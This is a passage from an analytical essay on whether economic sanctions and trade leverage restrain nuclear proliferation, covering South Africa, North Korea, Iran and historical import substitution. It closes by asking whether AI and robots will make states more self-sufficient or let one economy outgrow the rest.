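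Historians disagree about how complete this explanation is. Peter Liberman, in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001), found that security threats fit the program's timing only loosely, since South Africa began work before it faced much danger from abroad. He also gave weight to domestic politics, including the influence of nuclear scientists at the start and de Klerk's wish to rejoin the world economy at the end. De Klerk's motive is similar to those in Etel Solingen's account of rulers who depend on exports and foreign investment. Helen Purkitt and Stephen Burgess, in *South Africa's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), put more emphasis on American pressure and on white leaders' fear of leaving nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

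The American sanctions law of 1986 targeted apartheid more than South Africa's nuclear weapons. Its main conditions for relief were political, such as freeing Nelson Mandela and legalizing opposition parties. Only its ban on nuclear trade depended on South Africa joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepting full inspections. President George H. W. Bush lifted most of the sanctions on the day South Africa joined the treaty, but the law did not make dismantling the bombs a condition for lifting them.

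Sanctions probably contributed indirectly to South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. They made isolation expensive, and a government that wanted to end its isolation could hardly keep a secret arsenal. But sanctions had made isolation expensive for years while the arsenal grew. In the deterrence rule used earlier, the cost of the program was already high when its benefit, B, collapsed. The Cold War, white rule and the threat from Angola all receded within a few years, so historians cannot tell exactly how much sanctions contributed.

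### North Korea and its patrons

North Korea made its first plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon. It froze the reactor under a 1994 agreement with the United States, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 after the agreement broke down, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads at the start of 2025.

Nicholas Miller and Vipin Narang, in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), ask how a poor, isolated country managed to build nuclear weapons when much of the research on proliferation suggested it would fail. They point out that North Korea barely traded with the United States and so had little to lose from American sanctions. China protected it from the worst effects of other countries' sanctions because China feared a collapse on its border. North Korean artillery could also hit Seoul,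 which made a preventive attack on the North's nuclear reactor very dangerous.

North Korea's government had already survived a worse loss of trade than any sanctions have caused since. Around 1990, the Soviet Union stopped selling it oil and other goods on easy terms. The economy shrank for most of the decade, and Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that between 600,000 and a million people died in the resulting famine. The nuclear program continued. The formula for the loss from autarky treats a country as one consumer, so it is a poor guide to how much a government suffers when it can make its people bear nearly all the loss.

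North Korea is nonetheless one of the most trade-dependent countries in the world by Hirschman's measure. Japan, once a major partner, banned North Korean imports in 2006, and South Korea closed its joint industrial park with the North in 2016. China's share of the remaining trade rose above 90 percent. A country that does 95 percent of its trade with one partner scores at least 0.9 on Hirschman's index, which has a maximum of 1.

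China used some of this leverage after North Korea's 2016 and 2017 tests. It voted for Security Council resolutions that banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and capped refined oil deliveries at 500,000 barrels a year. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's output shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018.

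These sanctions had some effect on North Korea's diplomacy. At Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close facilities at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to the removal of the main sanctions imposed since 2016. President Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its bombs and its other plants. Kim had also stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, though he had announced in late 2017 that his deterrent was complete, so he may have felt less need to test. The sanctions seem to have made Kim willing to trade away part of the program, but nothing suggests that they made him willing to give up the weapons. China never cut off the crude oil that North Korea's economy runs on.

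Russia has been a second source of support for North Korea since 2023. It has supplied fuel, food and military equipment in return for artillery shells and, from late 2024, troops for the war against Ukraine. The two countries signed a mutual defense treaty in June 2024. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, an 11-country group that includes the United States, South Korea and Japan, reported in May 2025 that Russia had supplied more than a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, twice the annual UN limit for all countries combined.

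The monitoring team exists because Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts in March 2024. The panel had investigated breaches since 2009. The sanctions remain in force in 2026, but the Security Council has no replacement panel, and the 11 countries in the new team can't compel Russia or China to answer questions. North Korea's trade has largely recovered. By the end of 2025, its trade with China was back near the 2019 level of about $2.8 billion. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's economy grew 3.7 percent in 2024, its fastest growth in eight years.

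North Korea escaped economic pressure through its partners rather than through self-sufficiency. The neighbor it depended on heavily would not use its full leverage, and North Korea then found a second partner that wanted its weapons.

### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

Iran had more trade to lose. It relied partly on oil exports, and until 2012 it sold much of that oil to Europe, Japan and South Korea. But it had its own uranium mines and had learned to build centrifuges, so suppliers could slow its nuclear program by withholding goods but couldn't stop it. Sanctions therefore mainly targeted Iran's income.

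The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in stages from 2006. The harshest measures came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments. In 2015 Iran and six powers agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited enrichment and allowed close inspection in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored its sanctions.

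The table sets Iran's oil exports beside its nuclear activity. The export figures are approximate and are in millions of barrels a day.

| Period | Oil exports | Nuclear activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | Fell from 2.5 to 1.1 | Installed centrifuges rose to about 19,000 |
| 2016–early 2018 | Recovered to about 2.5 | Stayed within the deal's main limits |
| 2019–2020 | Fell to about 0.5 | Broke the limits one after another |
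| 2021–2024 | Recovered to about 1.5 | Enriched uranium to 60 percent and built up a stockpile |

Iran's nuclear program grew during both collapses in exports and shrank only after a deal that gave Iran sanctions relief in exchange for accepting limits, which suggests that economic damage did not produce restraint directly. Sanctions did help bring Iran to that deal, since Hassan Rouhani won the 2013 presidential election partly by promising to end them. But the United States had also made a large concession by accepting that Iran could keep some enrichment, and sanctions probably would not have produced an agreement without that concession.

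After the American withdrawal, Iran kept to the limits for about a year while it waited for Europe to make up some of its losses. It began to exceed them in 2019, when sanctions were tightly enforced. Some advocates of sanctions blame poor enforcement for what followed. Jewish Virtual Library's *Return to Maximum Pressure on Iran* attributes Iran's oil income of $54 billion in 2022 and $53 billion in 2023 to lax enforcement under President Biden. Looser enforcement and Chinese refiners' demand for cheap oil certainly gave Iran money, but they don't explain why it began to exceed the limits.

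In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to restore the old UN sanctions, which took effect that September. Russia and China rejected the move. The restored sanctions added little economic pressure, because American sanctions already covered oil and banking and China was already ignoring them.

### Relief that governments don't believe in

Iran's response to the American withdrawal fits Miller's argument for CNAS that the United States weakens its own threats when it punishes states that have shown restraint. Miller quotes Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official, who warned that targets can come to think "there is almost nothing that they can do" to satisfy the country sanctioning them.

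In Iraq, Miller's first example, sanctions continued after the country dismantled its weapons programs following the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that compliance on weapons should be enough to lift the sanctions. The United States invaded in 2003, largely because it wrongly believed that the programs still existed. But George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Containing Iraq: Sanctions Worked* (2004) that sanctions had pushed Iraq to accept disarmament and denied it the money and imports it needed to rearm. Both arguments can be right, since Iraq stayed disarmed without being promised anything but saw less and less reason to cooperate with the inspectors who could have proved it had disarmed.

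Libya did receive relief after Muammar Qaddafi agreed in December 2003 to give up a nuclear program built around centrifuges bought from A. Q. Khan's network. The United States lifted most of its sanctions over the next three years. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. The air campaign was a response to his attacks on the rebels, not to anything nuclear, and he had enjoyed normal trade for years by then. So Libya is stronger evidence about the safety of a ruler who disarms than about sanctions relief. Within days of the first airstrikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said publicly that disarming had left Libya open to attack, although it had an obvious interest in justifying North Korea's own bombs.

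Miller also cites the 1994 agreement with North Korea, which froze its plutonium production for eight years. North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium, but only after the United States had repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. Miller recommends that presidents consult Congress more closely, so that a later vote is less likely to undo a deal, and that Washington use export credits to deliver benefits quickly. Washington may also have to lift some sanctions imposed for other reasons. Even with these steps, a later president could still withdraw from a deal, as happened with the Iran deal in 2018.

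### From air strikes to Operation Economic Outcast

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. On February 28, 2026, the two countries attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck ships in the Strait of Hormuz to block oil and gas exports from the Gulf, and in April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports.

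Iran's control over the strait gave it leverage. When oil prices passed $100 a barrel, the United States eased its sanctions on Iranian and Russian oil for a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Launches All-Out Pressure on Iran*. A preliminary deal temporarily reopened the strait in June. The deal soon collapsed, and the United States restored the blockade in July.

The US Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast against Iran on August 24. Its launch statement, *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, says the campaign aims to cut every economic lifeline "until Tehran stands alone". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent began with a warning, giving China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and others time to cut their ties with Iran before they would face secondary sanctions, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US threatens sanctions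 against countries, companies buying Iranian oil*.

On December 2, Treasury Secretary Bessent claimed that the operation had "halted the regime's oil trade" in just 100 days (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). The Treasury had sanctioned 185 more organizations, 66 people and 31 ships. Iran's currency had hit a record low a few days earlier, and food prices were rising sharply.

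The Treasury said that Iran had loaded no oil since August 25, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury says Iran has stopped loading oil since August* (2026), and independent data support much of this claim for crude oil. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran's Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) found no visible sign of loading after September 17, and vessel-tracking estimates in Bloomberg's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026) show none in September or October. Tanker tracking can miss ships that switch off their transponders, but the estimates all point to a near-total stop.

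The rest of Iran's oil trade has continued. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran evades Hormuz blockade exporting oil over land, sea*, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes more than 180 cargoes of bottled gas, bitumen, refined products and petrochemicals that left Iran during the blockade, worth about $1 billion in total. More than a third went to the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries Bessent had warned. Iran also sends oil by land to Iraq and across the Caspian Sea to Russia. The American military says it has kept Iran from exporting more than $33 billion of oil. The cargoes that got through are worth about 3 percent of that amount.

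The route through Iraq may matter more. Fereidun Fesharaki of the consultancy FGE NexantECA told Bloomberg that 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day still reached the market that way. If oil sold at $70 a barrel, 250,000 barrels a day would bring in $6.4 billion a year, about 12 percent of Iran's oil income in 2023. Smugglers and middlemen would take part of that.

The naval blockade was mostly responsible for the halt. Hilotin reported in *Iran oil exports collapse* that exports had already fallen by 89 percent by June, before the operation began. The Treasury dates the last loading to one day after its warning, too soon for buyers to have changed their plans in response. The financial campaign may have hurt Iran's currency and made it harder for the country to spend what it earned. A blockade is an act of war and works whether or not China agrees to stop buying, so we can learn little from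 it about how effective threats to withhold trade are.

The full economic effect may also be recent. Iran had a large reserve of crude on tankers off Malaysia and kept selling it after new shipments stopped. The reserve fell from about 70 million barrels in January to 14.6 million in July and at most 3.8 million in November, according to figures from the tracking firm Windward in MarineLink's *Iranian Floating Crude Storage Drops to Under 4 Million Barrels* (2026). Fesharaki expected the money to run out by the end of November. It is too early to conclude that Iran can withstand losing that money.

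### What has happened to the nuclear program?

None of these figures measures nuclear restraint. Evidence of restraint would be a smaller stockpile of enriched uranium, the return of inspectors, or an agreement to limit enrichment. By early December 2026, Iran had provided no such evidence.

Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on June 13, 2025, which could make up to 10 bombs if enriched further. The IAEA would normally check such material every month but has not been able to since June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency can't establish how much uranium there is now or where it is.

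A second unknown is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA said in a confidential report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency in November that it would not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany called this "stonewalling".

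American intelligence agencies believe that Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants a nuclear weapon more than his father did, and that his father's killing strengthened Iran's nuclear ambitions. They had seen no move to restart enrichment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, a July summary of *New York Times* reporting. Khamenei has been in hiding since the strike that killed his father, so much of the information about his views dates from before the war and deserves some caution.

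Iran appears to be protecting what it has left. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) reports that Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels under the mountain in the autumn of 2025. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work at the site in 2026 than in any earlier year. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Iran Has Prepared Several Bills on Leaving the NPT* (2026) reports that the member of parliament Ebrahim Azizi said in November that several bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty were ready and awaited a decision by Iran's leaders. The bills may be a bargaining tactic, since Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the treaty for years.

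Economic pressure had not changed Iran's bargaining position by early November either. Bloomberg reported no major concessions, and Fesharaki thought the two sides were further apart than before the June deal. He attributed this partly to the Republican defeat in the midterm elections, which made Trump look weaker to Tehran. In September, American assessments described in Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) suggested that Iranian leaders felt they now understood the limits of American pressure and the value of the strait.

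Iran's government has reason to expect punishment whatever it does. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was complying, and attacked Iran in June 2025 between rounds of talks. China, Iran's main customer, bought its oil for years but has not tried to break the blockade, so Iran lacks the kind of patron that protected North Korea. Iran's leaders are probably holding out because they fear for their survival and doubt that concessions would make them safer.

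### Do attacks delay programs or spur them?

Bombing a nuclear plant, an extreme form of denial, would remain possible against a self-sufficient state. The historical evidence on whether such attacks work is thin and mixed. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann reviewed past attacks on nuclear facilities and concluded that some had delayed programs, but under conditions that would be hard to repeat. Selection effects also complicate this evidence, because governments tend to attack when they expect to succeed.

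Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 was long the standard example of a successful strike on a nuclear program. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) challenges this view, using Iraqi documents and interviews with scientists. Before the attack, Iraq was drifting toward a weapons option without a firm program. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French engineers and international inspectors would have watched it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein approved a secret program to enrich uranium and gave it far more staff and money. Iraq might have had a bomb within a few years if the 1991 war and the inspections that followed had not stopped the program.

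Israel destroyed Syria's nearly finished reactor in September 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. North Korea had helped build the reactor, and Syria could not easily have replaced it alone. Civil war began less than four years after the attack, so nobody knows whether Syria would have tried again. The contrast with Iraq suggests that an attack sets a country back longest if it bought its program from abroad. A country that can make its own equipment will recover sooner, from export controls as well as from attacks.

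Iran can make its own nuclear equipment. In 12 days, the 2025 strikes did more damage to its enrichment plants than two decades of sanctions. But the strikes also left the IAEA unable to find Iran's enriched uranium, and they may have given more influence to some officials who had long argued that only a bomb would deter an attack. Sanctions worked more slowly and often failed to restrain the program, but they got Iran to accept limits under the 2015 deal that inspectors could check.

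American intelligence agencies assessed that the strikes might have set Iran back by only six months if it had started repairs at once. Yet as of July 2026, more than a year after the first attack, the agencies had seen no move to resume enrichment, so physical damage alone doesn't seem to explain the pause. Iran's leaders may be waiting because they expect the United States and Israel to bomb any plant they reopen. If so, the threat of further strikes is restraining them, but it also gives them a stronger reason to want a nuclear weapon.

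## Have earlier technologies freed states from economic pressure?

Germany, South Africa and Russia have all tried to escape economic pressure by making at home what they used to import, a policy known as import substitution. Their efforts are the closest evidence for what AI might do. The comparison is rough, because these governments replaced one product at a time, while AI and robots might make many kinds of production cheaper at once.

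### German nitrogen

In 1914 explosives and much of the world's fertilizer depended on nitrate from Chile, and Germany was the largest buyer. The British blockade soon cut off Germany's supply. In 1913 the chemical company BASF had opened a plant at Oppau that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air. When ammunition ran short in late 1914, the company began turning this ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, according to BASF's *1914*. Losing Chilean nitrate sped up production, but German scientists had developed the process before the war, as 1914-1918-Online's *Nitrate* (2014) points out. A second plant opened at Leuna in 1917, and by 1918 synthetic ammonia supplied roughly half of Germany's nitrogen.

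Synthetic nitrogen kept the German army supplied during the First World War but did much less to protect civilians from the blockade. The German Chemical Society thinks the war would very likely have been shorter without synthetic nitrogen (*Haber-Bosch process*). German war production was higher in 1918 than in any earlier year, according to a 2022 review in a CIA journal of the historian Nicholas Mulder's book *The Economic Weapon*. But the army's explosives took priority over fertilizer, and harvests shrank. Mulder estimates that hunger and illness caused by the blockade killed 300,000 to 400,000 people in Central Europe.

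### Fuel and rubber under the Four Year Plan

Germany had plenty of coal but little oil, and its generals came out of the First World War determined never again to depend on foreign fuel. By the mid-1920s German chemists had two ways to make oil from coal (Krammer, 1978, *Fueling the Third Reich*). Hydrogenation forces hydrogen into coal at high temperature and at least 200 times normal air pressure. The Fischer-Tropsch process uses steam to turn coal into gas, then a catalyst to turn the gas into liquid. Only hydrogenation produced good aviation fuel, so the Nazi government favored it.

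Imported oil was several times cheaper than oil made from coal. In December 1933 the German government guaranteed the chemical company I. G. Farben a minimum price for its synthetic gasoline, and by the end of 1936 it had raised the duty on imported gasoline to about 271 marks a tonne. In a secret memorandum in August 1936, Hitler demanded that Germany complete its fuel production program within 18 months and called the cost of home-made materials "quite irrelevant" (translated in German History in Documents and Images, *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky (August 1936)*).

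The resulting Four Year Plan aimed to raise fuel output, including natural oil, from 1.4 million tonnes in 1936 to 4.3 million in 1940. It included ten new hydrogenation plants costing 1.15 billion marks. Steel, workers and private capital all ran short. Planners cut the target by 15 percent in 1938, and Krammer found that output in 1940 was still about 5 percent below the reduced target. That is roughly 3.5 million tonnes, about four-fifths of the original goal.

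When the Second World War began, synthetic plants provided about 38 percent of Germany's oil supply of 3.8 million tonnes a year. Britain imported 12 million tonnes that year. From 1940 to 1944, synthetic fuel met about half of Germany's needs, according to German History in Documents and Images. Much of the rest came from Romania, which produced 5.5 million tonnes of crude in 1941, while Germany produced 4.1 million tonnes of synthetic oil.

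Rubber was a clearer success. The table shows amounts in thousands of tons, using American survey data from 1945 that the hobby site Panzerworld compiled in *Yearly Production and Consumption*.

| Year | Synthetic output | Natural imports | Reclaimed | Synthetic share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 5 | 92 | 29 | 4% |
| 1939 | 22 | 77 | 32 | 17% |
| 1941 | 69 | 27 | 44 | 49% |
| 1943 | 117 | 7 | 39 | 72% |

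Hitler complained in 1936 that Germany could already have been making 70,000 to 80,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. Germany took another five years to reach that output. It also managed with less rubber than its enemies thought possible. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy Tab B European Theatre*, an American planning document, put Germany's minimum need at about 200,000 tons a year, but in 1942 Germany used and exported only 124,000 tons.

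Germany never replaced several other imports. It needed Swedish iron ore, which was 45 percent iron, compared with 26 percent for German ore. It also needed foreign chromium and nickel to make hard steels. Hitler conceded in his memorandum that German farms could not feed the country. Even the synthetic fuel industry relied heavily on foreign help. I. G. Farben admitted in 1944 that it could make tetraethyl lead, an additive for aviation fuel, only because Americans had set up the plants shortly before the war.

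Making fuel at home also created a new weakness, because a few huge plants were easier to hit than tankers and wells scattered around the world. American bombers began attacking the hydrogenation plants in May 1944, and the German air force eventually had a tenth of the fuel it needed.

### Did the threat of sanctions push Germany toward war?

Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (2022) argues that sanctions helped to cause the kind of aggression they were meant to prevent. After the First World War, the League of Nations made a collective trade cut-off its main defense against aggressors. The threat worked against small states, helping to stop Yugoslavia's advance into Albania in 1921 and a war between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925. In 1935 the League imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. They failed to save Ethiopia, but in Mulder's account they alarmed Germany and Japan as well as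 Italy. All three tried to become self-sufficient, found that they lacked the raw materials, and set out to conquer territory that had them. Adam Tooze, a close friend of Mulder's, considers it no coincidence that Germany's Four Year Plan followed the sanctions on Italy, in an essay also called *The Economic Weapon*.

Other historians mostly accept that these governments feared a blockade, but some question how much the League's sanctions added to that fear. Sgard (2023), in *Compte rendu de "The Economic Weapon"*, doubts that sanctions mattered more than the Depression, and notes that Germany's economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, had already turned toward autarky in late 1934. German fuel policy supports this objection, since Germany sharply raised its duty on imported oil in April 1930, before Hitler took power, and I. G. Farben got its price guarantee almost two years before the League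 acted against Italy.

Liane Hewitt, in Tocqueville 21's *The Paradoxes of Liberal Peacekeeping* (2022), notes that in 1955 Henry Cord Meyer had already traced German plans for a self-sufficient bloc in Central Europe to the wartime blockade. Mulder (2022), in *Author's Response*, accepts the comparison but sees a large gap between those early visions and the practical decisions of the 1930s. If Meyer is right, the memory of a real blockade may have influenced Germany more than the threat of a new one. Irwin (2022), in *Nicholas Mulder, The Economic Weapon*, also quotes Mulder as writing that the fear of blockade drove the turn to autarky only "in part."

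Wilson (2023), in *Book Review*, finds that Mulder writes much more about the officials who designed sanctions than about the governments that the League hoped to deter, which makes it hard to judge how the threat of sanctions affected those governments.

Hitler's memorandum is direct evidence about one target, and it only partly fits Mulder's theory. Hitler never mentions the League or its sanctions in it. He complains about a lack of foreign currency and recalls the shortages of the last war. His main aim was conquest, and he wanted synthetic fuel as a means to it. He treats self-sufficiency as a temporary measure until Germany could seize more land and raw materials, and he ends by demanding that the army and the economy be ready for war within four years.

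Harrison (2023), in *Nicholas, Mulder, The Economic Weapon*, reads the book in a way that fits this evidence better. The rising powers already meant to overturn existing borders and expected sanctions when they tried. That expectation influenced which territories they attacked, when they attacked, and their preference for short wars. On this view, the fear of sanctions helped determine how Germany fought more than whether it fought. Similarly, a government that already wants a nuclear weapon may stockpile and build substitutes before starting a weapons program, and an outside observer could easily mistake those preparations for the cause of the program.

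### South African oil from coal

South Africa also had cheap coal and no oil. The state founded Sasol, its coal-to-fuel company, in 1950, but the company's first plant was small. Arab producers stopped selling oil to South Africa in 1973. After its 1979 revolution, Iran, which had come to supply about nine-tenths of South Africa's crude, did the same. The government built two much larger plants at Secunda for about 6 billion rand, with the American firm Fluor managing the construction. Both were running by the early 1980s.

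*Synfuels from coal*, a study from the period, expected Sasol's plants to supply half of South Africa's motor fuel. At its height, the synthetic fuel industry supplied more than a third of the country's total oil consumption, according to Daily Investor's *Vital South African industry disappearing in front of everyone's eyes*. By 1997, Sasol's Secunda complex was using 42 million tons of coal a year, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role* (1997) reports.

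Nobody outside the industry knew exactly what South Africa's synthetic fuel cost, because the country did not publish the figures. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World South Africa's synfuel issue* reports an estimate that compensation to refiners alone came to 3.5 billion rand, or $960 million, from 1985 to 1994. IISD's *Understanding the Role of Subsidies in South Africa's Coal-Based Liquid Fuel Sector* (2020) notes that subsidies tend to rise when oil is cheap, since that is when Sasol loses money. South Africa in effect paid to insure its fuel supply, and tended to pay more when imports were most attractive.

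Even with plants that made synthetic fuel from coal, South Africa had to buy most of its oil abroad, through middlemen who charged extra for breaking the embargo. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that the country had paid 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have. He also recalled times when it had only a week's supply left. Synthetic fuel probably made the embargo survivable by reducing how much oil South Africa had to buy in secret. Because the UN Security Council never made the embargo mandatory, oil still got through, and the plants never had to make up for a complete cut-off.

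Sasol's synthetic fuel did not protect South Africa when foreign banks refused to renew its loans in 1985. It also does not explain the country's nuclear program, which needed little from abroad. After sanctions ended, synthetic fuel was too expensive to compete with imports, and only one plant still operates.

### Russia since 2014

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union restricted its access to loans, weapons parts and oil technology. Russia responded with a drive to replace imports with domestic products, and it banned most Western food. Its farmers, who had been expanding for years, soon produced nearly all the pork and poultry the country ate. But many relied on foreign breeding stock and seed. In 2022 foreign companies still supplied more than 90% of Russia's sugar beet seed.

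Military equipment took longer to replace. Russia's newest frigates ran on Ukrainian gas turbines until Ukraine stopped selling them in 2014. The first frigate with Russian turbines entered service more than nine years later, in December 2023. For some smaller warships, Russia replaced German diesel engines with Chinese ones.

Russian companies designed the Baikal and Elbrus processors as alternatives to American ones, but depended on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. TSMC stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and no Russian factory could make equivalent chips.

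Russia had more success protecting domestic payments. Its central bank had launched a national card system in 2015, so Russians could still use their bank cards at home when Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022. Russia's foreign reserves protected it less well, because Western governments froze about half of the more than $600 billion that the central bank had built up, partly as a defense against sanctions.

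The 2022 sanctions exposed how much of Russian industry still relied on Western parts. Car production fell by about two-thirds that year, and the state-backed carmaker AvtoVAZ sold some new Ladas without airbags or anti-lock brakes. Chinese brands then took over much of the market. Airliners have been harder to replace. Russia redesigned its MC-21 airliner to fly without American engines and other Western parts. A version with Russian systems flew in April 2025, but airlines had not received any by the end of that year.

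Russia's weapons still contain many foreign parts. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia fired at Ukraine on one night in October 2025 contained more than 100,000 foreign-made components. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such figures because it wants tighter export controls, but independent examinations of wreckage have repeatedly found Western and Chinese electronics. Many of the parts are ordinary commercial chips that reach Russia through traders in China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

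China has used its position to charge Russia more. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found in 2025 that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for goods under Western export controls rose by 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. The controls therefore work partly like a tax. They have also made Russia much more dependent on China, although China has little wish to see Russia lose.

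### How dependence moved, and how long it took

Each of these countries reduced its need for the imports it set out to replace, but came to depend more on something else. Sometimes the new dependence was safer. Germany could defend its coal mines far more easily than a shipping route from Chile, and Russia has less to fear from China than from the United States. A supplier who sympathizes with a weapons program, or doesn't care about it, can be nearly as useful to a proliferator as self-sufficiency.

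Substitution was slow even when the science was already known. Synthetic rubber made up half of Germany's rubber supply about five years after Hitler demanded mass production in 1936, and the Secunda plants took most of a decade from the decision to build to full operation. Germany expanded nitrogen production faster because it already had a working plant when the blockade began. These times support the assumption in the earlier model of trade coercion that a country can't build major substitutes after a cut-off in time to avoid much of the harm. They also mean that other governments usually had years of warning. If AI shortened the time needed to design and build factories, countries could avoid more of the harm from a cut-off, and other governments would have less warning.

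Self-sufficiency did not make any of the three governments hostile. Hitler planned for war before Germany had much synthetic fuel, Russia seized Crimea before it started its import substitution drive, and South Africa's leaders adopted apartheid before Sasol made any oil. But self-sufficiency probably helped them persist. Without synthetic fuel, Germany could hardly have kept its air force flying until 1944, and Russia's card system and farms made the first months of sanctions easier to bear.

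But these countries are a skewed sample, because expensive domestic substitutes appeal mainly to governments that expect trouble, and many such governments are aggressive. France, by contrast, built nuclear reactors after the 1973 oil crisis largely to reduce its reliance on imported oil. By around 1990 they generated about three-quarters of its electricity, and France did not become more aggressive as a result. But it already had nuclear weapons, so its experience can't show whether greater self-sufficiency would tempt a country to acquire them.

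If AI makes domestic production cheap, countries could become more self-sufficient simply to save money, including many that have no quarrel with other states. Past cases provide little evidence of what a government would do if it became free of economic pressure without planning to.

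## Will AI make states more self-sufficient or more dependent?

AI could help a country replace many kinds of imports, starting with foreign expertise. South Africa needed such expertise for its Secunda plants, and Russia lacked it for its frigate turbines. AI that can design a turbine and diagnose its faults could do some of the experts' work for any government able to run it. It could also replace foreign programmers, accountants and lawyers.

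Robots could let rich countries make goods they now import largely because wages are lower abroad, such as clothes, toys and phones. A robot costs about as much to run in Ohio as in Vietnam, so robots with human-like dexterity would remove much of the reason for this trade.

AI could also speed up the search for substitute materials, such as strong magnets that need no rare earths. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals in 2023. But someone still has to make a promising material, test it and build a factory for it. Germany needed about five years to mass-produce a rubber that its chemists already knew how to make.

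### What earlier automation did to trade

Most evidence suggests that earlier automation increased trade, though many people expected it, like AI, to bring production home. In *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (2018), Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that rich-country industries that adopted more robots bought more from poorer countries and increased their exports to them even more. Robots made firms more productive, so the firms expanded and needed more parts.

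Other researchers have found some reshoring, the return of production from abroad. Astrid Krenz, Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik estimated in 2021 that one more robot per thousand workers is associated with a 3.5 percent increase in reshoring. Marius Faber found in 2020 that robots in the United States had reduced employment in Mexico, mainly by reducing Mexican exports. These findings don't contradict the first study, because a firm can bring one product home and still import more of everything else.

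Hearing aids are a good test of how 3-D printing affects trade, because manufacturers switched to it almost completely in about 2007. *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?* (Caroline Freund, Alen Mulabdic and Michele Ruta, 2019) found that trade in hearing aids then grew by more than half compared with similar goods. Printing made hearing aids better and cheaper, but the countries that already exported them kept most of the business. Similarly, Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then announced in 2019 that it would close both and use the technology at suppliers in Asia.

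These studies cover machines that did a few tasks while people did the rest. As long as a factory needs people for some steps, wages influence where a firm builds it. If robots could do every step, the location would depend more on energy, materials and transport, and the studies' results would be a poor guide.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Very fast growth could make trade less important without replacing any particular import. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce nearly everything in the world. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output, so growth keeps speeding up. A larger economy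 then grows faster than a smaller one, and its lead widens.

Trade complicates this argument because countries that trade a lot grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it if everyone had the same AI. A country needs more than half of world output to pull away alone. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent.

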